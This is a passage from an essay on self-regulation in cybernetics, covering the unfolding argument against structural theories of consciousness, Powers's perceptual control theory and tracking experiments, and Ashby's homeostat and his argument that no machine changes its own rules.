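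Even tracking a system's overall state from step to step may not reveal its organisation. Albantakis (2025) points out in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* that two systems can share the same transitions between overall states while their components interact differently. Suppose two devices each have elements A and B that are either 0 or 1. In the first, A copies B's last value and B takes the opposite of A's last value, so the pair AB runs repeatedly through 00, 01, 11, 10. In the second, B alternates and A changes whenever B was 1, so the pair runs through 00, 01, 10, 11. An observer who sees only that each device cycles through four states cannot tell them apart, even though A and B depend on each other in the first device and B does not depend on A in the second.

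### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Unfolding Argument* that differences in organisation that do not affect behaviour are of no use to scientific theories of consciousness. They address theories that identify consciousness with a particular pattern of causal connections, such as integrated information theory and Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory. According to Lamme's theory, people see something consciously only when signals return from later to earlier stages of the visual system.

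In an experiment on consciousness, a researcher might flash a shape on a screen and ask whether the participant saw it. The evidence is a report, such as a spoken answer or a press of a button, or a measurement that reliably goes with such reports. A report is an output, and for any recurrent network there is a feedforward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, to any desired accuracy. Swapping one network for the other would therefore leave the result of every such experiment unchanged, although the theory classes only the recurrent network as conscious. If researchers believe the feedforward network's reports, the theory is false. If they dismiss the reports because the network has no loops, their only reason is the theory itself. According to Doerig and colleagues, researchers cannot appeal to brain activity either, because its connection to consciousness is what they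 are trying to discover.

In one of their examples, a surgeon replaces the recurrent brain tissue that processes a patient's hearing with a feedforward implant that receives and sends exactly the same nerve signals. The patient still reports hearing the rain and enjoying it. The argument also works in reverse, because one can insert a device with a very high Φ into a feedforward network and follow it with a component that cancels its effect on the signal. The outputs stay the same, but Φ can be as high as one likes. With the right insert, a network could report seeing a cat while integrated information theory implied that it was smelling ham.

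Supporters of integrated information theory had already accepted that a recurrent network and a feedforward one can give the same outputs. *Consciousness* (2014), a defence of the theory, says this and adds that the feedforward network usually needs many more parts. Doerig and colleagues agree, and suggest that brains are recurrent because they have to fit inside skulls. They suggest that Φ may therefore rise and fall with human consciousness even if consciousness does not consist in Φ.

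The replies dispute different steps of the argument. *When philosophical nuance matters* (2023) objects that the argument describes a system's function too coarsely. If a brain's function is only to turn sights and sounds into speech and movement, it could be performed without loops. If the function also includes how the brain's stages affect one another, loops can be part of it. *Time consciousness* (2021) traces the dispute to the assumption that time comes in separate moments, with an input at one moment and an output at a later one. Unfolding replaces returning signals with extra layers in space, so the two systems differ in how they produce a response but not in when they produce it. The latch example also depends on counting steps, so it doesn't show how well the equivalence holds for a system that changes continuously.

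Albantakis's deeper objection is that healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience, which gives those reports an authority that a substitute's might lack. On this view, identical reports are not identical evidence. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that integrated information theory then undermines itself. The theory begins from supposedly basic features of experience, which its supporters know about and report. If people would give the same reports whatever their experience was like, nobody has good reason to trust those reports, including the ones on which the theory rests. This is a serious problem for the theory as an account of consciousness, but it does not affect the claim that the two networks are wired differently, because one can check their wiring without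 relying on their reports.

*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2025) extends the argument to theories that Doerig and colleagues had exempted. Erik Hoel, who had earlier developed a general version with Johannes Kleiner, allows any substitute that preserves inputs and outputs, including a lookup table or the shortest program that does the same job. If a theory implies a different verdict on the shortest program than on the program a brain runs, it conflicts with the evidence, because the reports are the same in both cases. Hoel calls a theory trivial if it implies the same verdict on every program with those inputs and outputs. Such a theory amounts to the claim that whatever behaves as if it were conscious is conscious, and no experiment could count against it.

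Hoel proposes that continual learning avoids the dilemma. He cites a result by O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues that a feedforward network with fixed connections cannot universally replace a recurrent network whose connections change with experience. From this and the general dilemma, he concludes that present language models, which do not keep learning while in use, are not conscious. Two steps in this reasoning are open to question. As in the original argument, Hoel treats the substitute's reports as being as good as the original's, which Albantakis denies. And a large enough table would still seem to match a deterministic learner for a fixed number of steps, because it could list every possible history of experience and the response each would produce.

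The unfolding argument is weaker against theories of self-regulation than against theories of consciousness. Researchers have to rely on reports to tell whether someone is conscious, but they can open a thermostat and check whether anything in it subtracts one temperature from another. The argument would still threaten a theorist who claimed that a certain organisation gives a system its own goals but could not name any observable difference this makes, inside the system or outside it.

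### Intervening on the parts

An experimenter who can change the signals inside the latch and the delay circuit can tell them apart within three steps. The experimenter presents smoke at the first step only, then holds each circuit's output at 0 during the second. At the third step the latch stays off, because its only record of the smoke was the output that the experimenter held at 0. The delay circuit comes back on, because the original signal is still travelling along its wire. A loop-free circuit of another design might behave like the latch in this test but not in a different one, so the choice of intervention depends on which designs the experimenter wants to rule out.

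Doerig and colleagues reply that an electrode or a magnetic pulse applied to the brain is one more input, and a feedforward network could be built to react correctly to that as well. But the substitute then has to match the original at more places, so whether the two systems respond alike depends on which parts experimenters can set and read. If they can set and read every element at every step, they can work out which elements depend on which, and any substitute that passes all their tests must have the same pattern of dependence among those elements. The two systems could then differ only in what lies between or inside the elements.

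Neuroscientists already intervene on human brains in this way, though far more crudely, by applying a magnetic pulse through the skull and recording the electrical response at the scalp. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, report that the response spreads widely and varies from place to place in people who are awake. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, it stays near the site of the pulse and looks much the same at every electrode. An index based on this difference helps doctors assess patients with brain injuries, including some who cannot report anything. The index does not measure Φ, which nobody has computed for a real physical system and which, according to Barrett and colleagues, is not clearly defined for such systems. They add that the results fit weaker versions of integrated information theory equally well, and arguably fit rival theories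 too. The pulses do reveal a difference in how the brain's parts affect one another, which is the kind of evidence a theory of self-regulation needs.

Recording a system's internal activity is less informative. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, warn that attempts to find goals in a system's internal states depend on assumptions about what those states mean. Albantakis makes a related point about brains. An investigator may be able to tell from someone's neural activity what the person is looking at, but this doesn't show that the brain uses the information in that form. To find out whether a state affects what the system does, one has to change the state and see what happens.

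The two sealed thermostats show what this could mean for a goal. In the one that subtracts, changing the stored 20 to 22 makes the room settle around 22 degrees in any weather the heater can cope with, so a single part works as the reference value. The device with 31 entries has no such part. Changing its entry for 15 degrees from "on" to "off" leaves a room that is already near 20 where it is, but a room warming up from 10 gets stuck at about 15. An experimenter who has found a part that works as the reference value can then trace what sets it.

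## Who sets the value that a feedback system keeps to?

The physicist William Powers based a theory of behaviour on the claim that an organism's reference values arise inside it. *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior* (Powers, Clark and McFarland, 1960) described a person as a large set of feedback loops, each of which keeps something the person senses close to a reference value. The theory later became known as perceptual control theory.

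*Restoring Purpose in Behavior* (Yin, 2013) centers on the claim that organisms control what they sense, and that their actions vary as much as this requires. One example is a person holding an umbrella straight in the wind. Each gust pushes the umbrella, the arm pulls against it, and the umbrella barely moves. A recording of the arm muscles would closely match a recording of the wind, as if the nervous system turned wind into muscle contractions. But the match disappears as soon as the person stops caring where the umbrella is.

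### The arrow labelled "input"

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, blamed a diagram in Wiener's book *Cybernetics* (1948) for misleading a generation of psychologists and biologists. In the diagram, an arrow labelled "input" meets the feedback path at a subtractor, and the difference between the two drives the rest of the system. The arrow carries the reference value, but a psychologist takes "input" to mean a stimulus, such as a light or a sound. Stimuli enter elsewhere, where the feedback path branches off from the output.

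Engineers draw the reference value as an input because a user will set it from outside the system. Powers argued that in an organism, processes inside the body set the reference values, and nobody outside has access to them. He wrote that such a value can also be called a purpose.

The label affects how psychologists interpret experiments. In a standard tracking task, a person uses a control to keep a moving marker next to a fixed one. Psychologists usually diagram the distance between the markers as the error and the person as a device that turns errors into hand movements. Powers pointed out that a pilot can deliberately hold the artificial horizon above its mark to lose altitude. The distance is then an error only to an experimenter who wanted level flight, and the experimenter can correct it only by stopping and persuading the pilot to aim for something else.

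Yin makes a similar complaint about a textbook account of flies. A fly inside a rotating striped drum turns with the stripes but lags slightly behind. The textbook calls this slip the error, but Yin calls it the fly's input, which the brain compares with a reference value of zero. With a reference of zero, the two descriptions give the same numbers. They differ only if the reference can change, for instance if the fly sometimes lets the stripes drift past at a steady speed. To show that a reference value exists inside an animal, an experimenter therefore needs a case where it changes while the equipment stays the same.

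Powers (1989), in *Living Control Systems*, a collection of his papers, describes a worker who turns a valve all day, one way or the other, to keep a steam gauge at 327 pounds per square inch. The gauge shows only the current pressure, so the worker has to remember the target, and engineers who wanted to replace the worker had to build a reference signal into the machine. The production manager may also telephone and ask for a different pressure. The worker then remembers a value that somebody else chose, so where a value is stored and who chose it are separate questions. Powers's point about Wiener's arrow is mainly about where the value is stored.

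### The tracking experiments of 1978

Powers tested the theory with practised participants who used a control stick to move a short bar of light, the cursor, up and down a screen. Sixty times a second, a computer worked out where to put the cursor:

cursor = handle + disturbance

The disturbance was a slowly varying random number that participants could not see. A run usually lasted a minute. At the start the computer held the disturbance at zero, so Powers could measure where each person chose to keep the cursor.

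When he asked people to keep the cursor level with the centre of the screen, the cursor typically strayed by about 2% of the full range, and the handle's movements were a mirror image of the disturbance. He estimated the strength of the loop, called g in the heated-room example, as at least 30 for most participants. At a strength of 30, a disturbance that would otherwise move the cursor by 31 units moves it by one. Participants did just as well when he asked them to hold the cursor in "some other position" of their choosing, so the apparatus had not fixed the reference value. The reference could also be a pattern. Participants who chose a slow rhythm kept the cursor moving to it, while their hands moved irregularly to cancel the disturbance.

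In another experiment, the computer distorted the handle's effect on the cursor. Most people did not notice a mild distortion, but the curve relating their hand movements to the disturbance changed to the inverse of the distortion. Someone who plotted responses against disturbances would have attributed the curve's shape to the person, when it came from the computer program. Powers called this a behavioural illusion. It is awkward for the behaviourist reading of purpose, because the better a system controls something, the more the relation between disturbance and response reflects the system's surroundings.

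The last two experiments used four cursors, each with its own disturbance. The handle moved two of them in one direction and the other two in the opposite direction. Participants could hold any one cursor still while the rest wandered. Most were baffled at first when asked to keep some other aspect of the display constant, and some needed broad hints. Eventually most found possibilities such as keeping two cursors level with each other or three in a straight line. Powers counted 16 such possibilities, and a person could control only one at a time. The display and the handle were the same whichever one a person controlled, so Powers concluded that the person must determine which one is controlled.

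Ignoring sign, the handle's position usually had a correlation above 0.99 with the disturbance it was cancelling, while the controlled cursor usually had a correlation below 0.1 with either of them. This looks paradoxical, since the disturbance could reach the person only by moving the cursor. Powers concluded that "the very basis of experimental psychology breaks down", because a researcher using a standard analysis would dismiss the cursor as irrelevant to the behaviour.

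That conclusion is probably too strong, because feedback alone does not make the correlation vanish. In the heated room, the small shortfall from the setting rises and falls exactly with the weather. But Powers's data suggested that his participants' hands kept moving as long as the cursor was off its mark. In that case the error depends on the handle's speed rather than its position. A handle at any given height is moving up about as often as down, so the correlation between the cursor and the handle's position is roughly zero. An analysis that included the handle's speed might well have found the connection.

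### Testing what a system controls

Powers called his general method the test for the controlled quantity. An observer guesses which variable a system controls, works out how far a disturbance would move it if the system did nothing, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable moves much less than predicted, the system is probably controlling it. In a 1973 article, reprinted in *Living Control Systems*, Powers imagines a soldier standing at attention with one arm straight down. A sideways force of one kilogram should lift the arm to about 30° from the vertical. It moves 1°, so the soldier is holding it in place. The prediction already allows for gravity, so a hanging sandbag fails the test because it resists a push only as much as its weight implies.

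If the first guess is wrong, the observer tries other variables until one hardly moves. For example, a rat in a conditioning experiment presses a lever, which closes an electric circuit and delivers food. According to Powers, breaking the circuit does not alter the rat's next press, so the rat is not controlling the current. Holding the rat back with a harness makes it push forward at once, so its movement toward the lever is close to something it does control.

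The observer must also check that the system needs to sense the variable. When Powers covered the controlled cursor with a strip of cardboard, the participant lost control of it, while covering the other cursors made no difference. This step rules out objects that are merely hard to move. A gun barrel held by a good control system feels as if it were set in concrete, so pushing it would not show whether it was. The thermostat that looks up its responses in a table would still pass, because the test identifies control whether or not anything inside the system subtracts one value from another.

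### One action at several levels

Powers explains how one loop can set another's reference value with an example in which someone orders the soldier to point at a passing helicopter. The soldier's arm goes up and drifts slowly as the helicopter approaches. The arm resists a quick shove as before, so the soldier is still controlling its position. But if an observer radios the pilot to change course, the arm follows the helicopter and the angle between the arm and the line of sight stays near zero. The soldier must be controlling that angle too.

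On Powers's account, the pointing loop moves the arm only by changing the position loop's reference value, so the two loops do not conflict even though the position loop resists movement. Say the helicopter climbs from 40° above the horizon to 50°. The pointing loop senses a gap of 10° and raises the reference value for the arm's position. The arm is now below its reference, so the position loop raises the reference for muscular force. Lower loops in the spinal cord then adjust the effort of whole muscles until the sensed effort matches the reference set by the loop above.

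The lower levels explain how the soldier points, and the higher levels explain why. He raises his arm in order to point, and perhaps points in order to obey. An observer would have to test that guess too, by disturbing the soldier's obedience without disturbing his arm.

Powers and colleagues described a way to see two of the levels in a real arm. One person holds out an arm, and another rests a hand on it and suddenly pushes down. The first person has been told to swing the arm down as fast as possible on feeling the push. The arm first springs back up to where it was, then swings down. The fast lower loop corrects the push before the slower loop above it has changed the reference value. According to the paper, people cannot suppress the upward movement.

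The paper proposed six levels, which control muscle tension, simple sensations such as effort, arrangements, sequences, relationships and, at the top, whole systems such as a personality or a scientific discipline. Powers and colleagues admitted that the list might be peculiar to their culture, or even to themselves. Marken (2021), in *Exploring the Hierarchy*, describes two lines of later research, which test whether the loops are nested in this way and which kinds of variable each level controls. The wider theory remains contested. A reviewer in The Psychologist asked whether it could bring about a scientific revolution or was a radical but "ultimately hollow" idea.

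In the 1960 model, reference values come from memory. Each loop records what it has sensed, and a higher loop selects one of the recordings for it to reproduce. Powers and colleagues therefore called each loop autonomous in how it reaches its goal but controlled because it does not choose that goal. On this view, the organism selects its goals, but its surroundings supply much of their content.

A hierarchy of this kind does not by itself distinguish organisms from machines. Engineers often connect two controllers so that one sets the other's reference value, an arrangement called cascade control. In a chemical plant, a loop that controls the temperature of a tank may set the reference value for a loop that controls the flow of steam. The user sets only the temperature, and the steam loop's reference value arises inside the device, just as the soldier's arm position arises inside the soldier.

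### Can the test reveal where a reference value came from?

The test can sometimes find the immediate source of a reference value. In the helicopter example, an observer who sees the arm's reference position change can look for another variable that the change keeps constant, and will find the angle between the arm and the line of sight. The observer can then apply the same method to that angle's reference value. But the method works only while there is another loop to find, and it does not show whether that loop belongs to the system or to somebody operating it.

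Powers's analysis of a rat pressing a lever shows how an observer can measure a reference value without learning its source. If the rat keeps its food supply at 10 pellets a minute and each pellet takes 5 presses, it will press 50 times a minute. If the experimenter adds 4 free pellets a minute, the rat needs only 6 more and presses 30 times. With 10 free pellets, it stops pressing. The reference value is 10 pellets a minute, but the observer can't tell from these figures whether the rat was born with it or learned it, or whether the experimenter raised it by keeping the rat hungry.

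Yin says that the chief difference between organisms and existing man-made control systems is that an organism's reference signals are internal. A thermostat keeps to the temperature its user prefers and has no preference of its own. But Yin also allows that outsiders can influence an animal's reference values by depriving it of something it needs, or by manipulating its nervous system if they understood it well enough. If a scientist could adjust an animal's hunger with an electrode, the electrode would work much like a thermostat's dial. If organisms differed from thermostats only because nobody yet knows how to set their reference values, the difference would depend on the state of neuroscience. Yin therefore needs another reason to say that the preference belongs to the organism, and he points to the variables it needs to keep itself alive.

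### What sets the highest reference value?

If a higher loop sets the reference value of each lower one, something must set the reference value of the highest loop. Powers acknowledged this regress in the 1973 article. His diagram of a single loop left the source of its reference value unspecified, and when he added a loop above it, the question of ultimate sources had "simply been pushed up a level."

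 Each new level answers the question for the loop below it and raises the same question about itself.

In 1960, Powers and colleagues proposed that "noise" or the random activity of a separate system sets the highest reference values, rather than a further loop. They called this system the N-system, after "negentropy", a term for an increase in order. It works from birth, before the organism has learned anything. It monitors a group of bodily variables, probably including those behind hunger and other drives, and genes fix the reference values for them. Powers later called these variables intrinsic quantities.

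When an intrinsic variable departs from its inherited value, the N-system reorganises connections among nerve cells more or less at random, and faster when the error is larger. Suppose a thirsty toddler reaches for things, cries and pulls at cupboard doors. If a new arrangement of loops leads to a drink, the thirst falls, reorganisation slows, and that arrangement tends to remain, even if nothing identifies it as the right one. Random changes produce candidate goals such as "find a cup", which the N-system never issues itself, and the inherited values affect which of them last.

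Yin ends the regress differently, at what Ashby called essential variables, such as body temperature and blood sugar, which an animal must control to stay alive. If one keeps asking why an animal does something, the answers end at these variables. For blood pressure, the reference value is the built-in firing rate of certain cells in the brainstem. A newborn can sweat when hot but cannot leave a burning room, so it needs to develop further levels of control that serve the same variables.

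A hunger striker is a difficult case for Yin's version, because the person's highest goal seems to work against an essential variable. The 1960 version handles this case better, because hunger creates growing pressure to reorganise but does not directly set the striker's goals. A political aim can therefore survive for a long time before the pressure changes it, if it ever does. But it is hard to see why a goal that arose from random rewiring should count as the striker's own choice, even if nobody else set it.

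Both versions trace back to values that evolution supplied, so organisms can count as self-regulating in the strict sense only if selecting some of their reference values is enough. By that standard, the chemical plant's controller also qualifies to a small extent, because one of its loops sets the reference value of another. Systems therefore seem to differ in how far they select their own reference values, and organisms do so far more than ordinary controllers.

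### Goals that can be given and stated in words

In 1969, Pask distinguished systems by how people learn what a system's goals are. An observer of a taciturn system, such as a thermostat or a cat, has to discover its goal or assert one. A language-oriented system can accept a goal from anyone who speaks its language and can state its own goals in that language.

An observer can use the test for the controlled quantity to discover the goals of taciturn systems, which cannot state their goals. Powers's participants were language-oriented, so he could ask them to hold the cursor at the centre. With such participants, an observer can check what they say and how they respond to disturbances against each other. For example, someone who says they are keeping two cursors level should correct any disturbance to the gap between them. Neither kind of evidence shows where the goal came from, though,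 since a participant told to keep the cursor at the centre will sincerely state that goal.

Language also lets outsiders influence reference values that Powers described as inaccessible, though less directly than a dial sets a thermostat. He noted that a tracking experiment can proceed only if the participant complies, and people comply for their own reasons, such as wanting to be helpful or to get paid. An instruction therefore changes a person's reference value only through goals the person already has. The soldier could refuse to point at the helicopter, whereas an ordinary thermostat has no other goal that could lead it to reject a setting.

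Pask also claimed that people spend much of the day setting goals. On Powers's theory this is true in a rather trivial sense, because anyone pointing at a moving object constantly sets new goals for the position of their arm, all of which serve the existing goal of pointing at the object. Deciding to learn the piano may be more interesting, if the decision serves no existing goal. But it might serve a higher goal, such as impressing a friend, without the person knowing it.

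### Artificial systems that set subgoals

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) distinguish a system's ability to judge its own performance from the source of the standard it uses. A controller continually measures its distance from a target. A reinforcement learner, which learns from numerical rewards, can also judge an action by its later consequences. In both cases somebody else specified what counts as success. Rafiee and Sutton say the same of large language models, and add that these models cannot evaluate their own outputs without external signals. Current models can check and revise their own work, so this second claim is too strong, but that does not affect the point about who sets the standard. Large language models also accept goals in words and can state them, so they fit Pask's description of language-oriented systems. Fitting that description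 therefore does not show that a system sets its own goals.

Some artificial systems generate goals that nobody gave them individually. Rafiee and Sutton mention programs that reward themselves for getting better at predicting or controlling their surroundings, and others that construct new objectives from experience or learn subtasks of their own. In Powers's terms, these systems set their own lower reference values, but a designer decided that improvement should count as success. Rafiee and Sutton conclude that full autonomy "remains unrealized". On their account, the programs lack the self-maintenance of an organism, whose actions can succeed or fail by its own standards because it has to keep itself going. Gomila and Müller (2012), in *Challenges for Artificial Cognitive Systems*, had also made having its own goals part of the definition of a cognitive system, but without requiring the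 system to be alive.

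## Can a system change its own rules?

Systems that change their own rules are self-regulating in the strict sense, as are systems that change their own reference values. If an installer reverses a thermostat's wiring, the thermostat follows the new rule and overheats the room. In the 1940s Ashby designed a machine that could recover from this kind of fault by altering its own connections. He later argued, however, that strictly speaking no machine changes its own rules.

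### Ultrastability

Ashby called the ability to recover in this way ultrastability. An ultrastable system has essential variables, which must stay within certain limits, and two feedback loops. The fast loop makes ordinary corrections, like those of a thermostat. The slow loop acts only when an essential variable crosses a limit. It then changes the rule that the fast loop follows, and keeps changing it until the variable is back within its limits.

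One of Ashby's examples was a kitten learning about a fire. The kitten may at first walk right up to the flames, and its skin becomes painfully hot. Its behaviour then changes more or less at random, and changes again if the new behaviour also gets it burned. Eventually it happens on behaviour that keeps it warm at a safe distance. This behaviour lasts because the kitten's skin temperature no longer goes past the limit. Powers's system for reorganising nerve connections works in much the same way.

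According to lecture notes by the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo (2006), Ashby thought that many organisms face both frequent small disturbances to their main variables and occasional lasting changes in their circumstances. A walker's fast loop can deal with a small disturbance such as a gust of wind. A sprained ankle changes the effect of every later step, so the old way of walking may no longer work. Ashby suggested that the slow loop acts through step functions, which are quantities that hold one value for a long time and then jump to another. Di Paolo adds that the mechanisms in real organisms have yet to be specified.

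### What the homeostat did

Ashby finished a working model, the homeostat, in 1948. It had four identical units, each with a magnetic needle that could swing to either side of a central position. Each unit sent out an electric current in proportion to its needle's distance from the centre. The current went to the other three units and back to the unit itself, so every needle pushed on every other. A stepping switch in each unit helped set the strength and direction of the pushes. Each switch had 25 positions, and Ashby took their values from a table of random numbers. The four switches together allowed 25^4 = 390,625 combinations. If a needle strayed past its limit, a relay moved that unit's switch to the next position.

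Once the machine had found a stable combination, Ashby could push one needle aside, and all four would move before the fast loop returned them to the centre. He could also reverse a connection by hand, so that a push which used to correct an error now increased it. The needles then swung past their limits, and the switches stepped through combinations until one brought the needles back. Ashby compared this with an experiment in which a surgeon crossed the nerves to opposing muscles in a spider monkey's arm and the animal regained its coordination.

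In another demonstration, Ashby joined two of the needles with a glass fibre, which forced them to move together. The machine found settings that were stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, those settings became unstable and the search began again. The settings the machine kept therefore depended on the conditions in which it had searched, and Ashby did not need to know which ones would work.

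The search was blind, however, and blind searches scale badly. Suppose a system has 20 parts, each with an even chance of being right on any trial. Getting all 20 right at once takes about a million trials on average, while settling them one at a time takes about 40. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle simulated the classic design and found that adding units lengthened the search. Ashby's answer was to build large systems from smaller ultrastable ones, an arrangement Di Paolo's notes call multistable.

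The homeostat also did nothing except return to rest. The neurophysiologist Grey Walter compared it to a cat by the fire that stirs only when disturbed, then finds a comfortable position and goes back to sleep.

### One variable or two

A much smaller device shows why it is hard to say whether such a machine changes its own rule. Let x be an essential variable with a limit of 10. At each step the device multiplies x by a number a, which starts at 2. If x is above 10, the device sets a to 0.5 before multiplying.

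| Step | x | a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.5 |

Someone who records only x will see 8 followed by 16 the first time and by 4 the second, so the rule seems to have changed from doubling to halving. As with Ashby's pendulum, the observer can resolve this by recording another variable, in this case a. Each state then has exactly one successor: x = 8 with a = 2 leads to 16, and x = 8 with a = 0.5 leads to 4. The same rule applies at every step from 0 to 7. If x is above 10, a becomes 0.5, and otherwise a stays as it is; then x becomes a times x.

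### Ashby's argument of 1962

Ashby had worked on this puzzle for years. In *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (1947), he noted that many people denied that a machine could be determinate and still undergo spontaneous changes of organisation. The nervous system seemed to him a counterexample, since there was much evidence that it had both properties. According to Cosma Shalizi's *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, Ashby's solution was that a system's organisation can appear to change if some of its variables are step functions of the others. The number a in the small device is a step function of this kind.

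Fifteen years later, Ashby was much less willing to call such a system self-organising. In *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), he distinguished two meanings of the term. In the first, parts that start out separate form connections with each other, as nerve cells do in an embryo. He accepted this meaning. In the second, a system changes from a bad way of behaving to a good one. He wrote that "No machine can be self-organizing in this sense" (quoted in *More on self-organisation varieties*).

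Ashby's argument starts from his definition of a machine, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *Machine* gives as "a set of states closed under a mapping". Every state in the set has a successor that is also in the set. Ashby used "organisation" to mean this mapping, which is the machine's rule. Suppose the rule changes from f to g. The machine's own state cannot have caused the change, because f already specifies what follows from every state the machine can be in.

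Ashby argued that a system whose rule depends on its state still has only one rule. He drew a parallel with Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies falls with the second power of the distance between them. If the power varied with the distance, physicists would write one new law for all distances rather than conclude that the law changed whenever a planet moved. Similarly, suppose a machine with three states had a separate rule for each. Each rule would apply only in its own state, so whatever it implied about the other two states would never happen. The parts that do apply would together form one ordinary rule.

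The change from f to g must therefore come from something outside the set of states, which acts on the machine as an input. An investigator can enlarge the machine to include that source, and Ashby allowed that the original machine is then self-organising within the larger whole. In the small device, x is self-organising within the pair of x and a. But the pair has its own rule, which does not change, and enlarging the machine again would only produce another machine with a fixed rule. Ashby thought that the phrase "self-organizing" encouraged confusion and that people should probably stop using it.

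Ashby applied this to his own invention, the homeostat. Jeffrey Goldstein explains in his introduction to a 2004 reprint of the paper that the homeostat changed because an upper level reset the lower level's connections at random, not because the machine had some innate tendency to change itself. Ashby had wired the random numbers into the switches in advance, though, so the machine as a whole was deterministic. Even with real chance, the machine would not have changed its own rules, because a fixed rule would still have given the probability of each next state.

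### How much the argument rules out

Given Ashby's definitions, the argument is valid, but it rules out less than it seems to. If an organism is a state-determined system, as Ashby believed, the argument applies to the organism as much as to the homeostat. It therefore gives no reason to think that organisms change their own rules and machines do not. Shalizi objects that most people who speak of self-organisation do not use the word in this sense. That seems right, since people who say that a child has changed her way of dealing with strangers don't mean that a complete description of the child and her surroundings would contain no constant rule.

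One could therefore answer Ashby by drawing the system's boundary to include whatever changes the rule. He had conceded that this is possible, but it is too easy, because a thermostat taken together with the installer who rewires it also changes its own rule. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System* cites a 1960 argument by the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster that only organisms and environments taken together organise themselves, which would push the boundary out further. The homeostat does not settle where the boundary belongs, because Ashby could treat some of its units as an animal and the rest as the animal's environment, and nothing in the machine marked the line between them.

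But the answer depends on more than where an investigator draws the boundary. Suppose a second device replaces the small device's limit with a timer that sets a to 0.5 after four doublings. Starting from 1, the two devices produce the same numbers. Starting from 3, the device with the limit gives 3, 6, 12, 6, 3, while the device with the timer gives 3, 6, 12, 24, 48, 24. An investigator can include the timer in the system as easily as the limit, and in both cases the enlarged system has a fixed rule. But x affects when a changes only in the device with the limit. An experimenter can check this by altering x and watching a, so the difference is a fact about the devices and not about how someone describes them. This test excludes anything that would have changed the rule regardless of what the system was doing, but it doesn't exclude the installer, who may well come because the room is too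 hot.

A second answer to Ashby is that a fixed higher rule can still select among lower ones, and the selection can matter. Suppose the device tries the settings 2, 0.5 and 0.05 for a in order, moving to the next each time it measures x above 10. Suppose also that the surroundings multiply x by a further factor at each step.

| Surroundings multiply x by | Values of x | Setting the device keeps |
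|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 8, 4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1, 6, 36, 54, 8.1, 1.2 | 0.05 |

The higher rule and the list are the same in both rows, but the device ends up with a different lower rule in each. Its builder could have supplied the list without knowing which surroundings the device would meet. The example also shows why Ashby's second loop has to be slow. If the surroundings had no effect and x stood at 72 when the device reached 0.5, the next value would be 36. That is still above the limit, so the device would abandon a setting that was working.

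In a passage that Principia Cybernetica Web reproduces, Ashby complained of hearing "ad nauseam" that machines cannot select, and argued that every machine selects as it goes to equilibrium. But Shalizi points out that some systems never settle down, including certain chaotic ones that wander over nearly all the states open to them. Ashby's claim also makes selection too common to be of much use here, since it implies that a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl selects the bottom. The homeostat does something more specific, because it selects among rules using a standard, the limits on its needles, that is separate from those rules.

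A system can make laws for itself without being exempt from the laws of physics. Ashby's mapping includes everything that determines the system's next state, including its physics and any habits or settings. A parliament can amend a tax law without changing how its members' neurons behave or the procedure it follows for amendments. Anyone who holds that organisms make their own laws can therefore accept Ashby's conclusion about the whole mapping and say that they meant something more like the tax law.

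### Given laws and self-made laws

*A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals* (Ziemke and Sharkey, 2001) describes the view of the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who wrote in 1928 that only humans can change a machine's rules, because humans built those rules into it. He thought that a living thing contains its own functional rule, along with the material the rule needs to repair damage. The homeostat is a counterexample to part of this view, because its connections changed without anyone touching the switches. It doesn't refute the rest, since a human had supplied the limits and all 390,625 combinations.

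Roboticists took up the question again in the 1990s. In *When are robots intelligent autonomous agents?*, Steels (1995) distinguished automatic systems from autonomous ones, a contrast he credited to his colleague Tim Smithers. An automatic system steers itself along a path and corrects for disturbances, but somebody else has given it the laws it tries to satisfy. An autonomous system develops its own laws, as the citizens of a self-governing Greek city did.

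Smithers (1997), in *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, complained that roboticists used "autonomous" so loosely that it added nothing to their existing terms. The complaint had some merit. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, found the word applied even to remotely controlled vehicles that might explore Mars, and they quote Smithers using it in 1992 for systems that merely perform tasks reliably and robustly. By 1997 he wanted to reserve it for systems that are "self-law making, not just self-regulating". He uses "self-regulating" in the engineers' weak sense, so his self-law making is close to self-regulation in the strict sense. His reason was partly practical. The places where people live and work have a stable large-scale structure, but their details change unpredictably, so a robot there will often meet situations it has never experienced.

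If making a law means changing the whole mapping, Ashby's argument rules out the distinction, because then nothing makes its own laws and every system is automatic. The distinction holds if it concerns lower rules that a system changes because of what has happened to it. A thermostat with a fixed circuit is then automatic, and the homeostat makes laws, though only by picking them from a list. That is probably less than Smithers wanted. Yet the homeostat coped with the glass fibre, which was a new situation for it, so the practical need he describes does not by itself require more than a long enough list and enough time to search it. If no combination on the list had worked, the switches would have kept stepping for as long as they had power. A machine that could add new settings to its list would be less restricted, but it would need some rule for adding them, and Ashby's argument would apply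 to that rule too.

The homeostat's limits, unlike its list, determine which rules count as good, and the machine never alters them. Froese and his colleagues see the same problem in robotics generally. In their view, most of the work up to 2007 showed how artificial agents could satisfy constraints that somebody else had defined, and did not ask how such constraints could arise from an agent's own operation. A machine could change its limits without contradicting Ashby's argument. For example, a third loop could raise the small device's limit from 10 to 20 under certain conditions, and one fixed rule would still cover x, a and the limit together. But the third loop would also need a standard, which leads to the same regress that Powers met with reference values.

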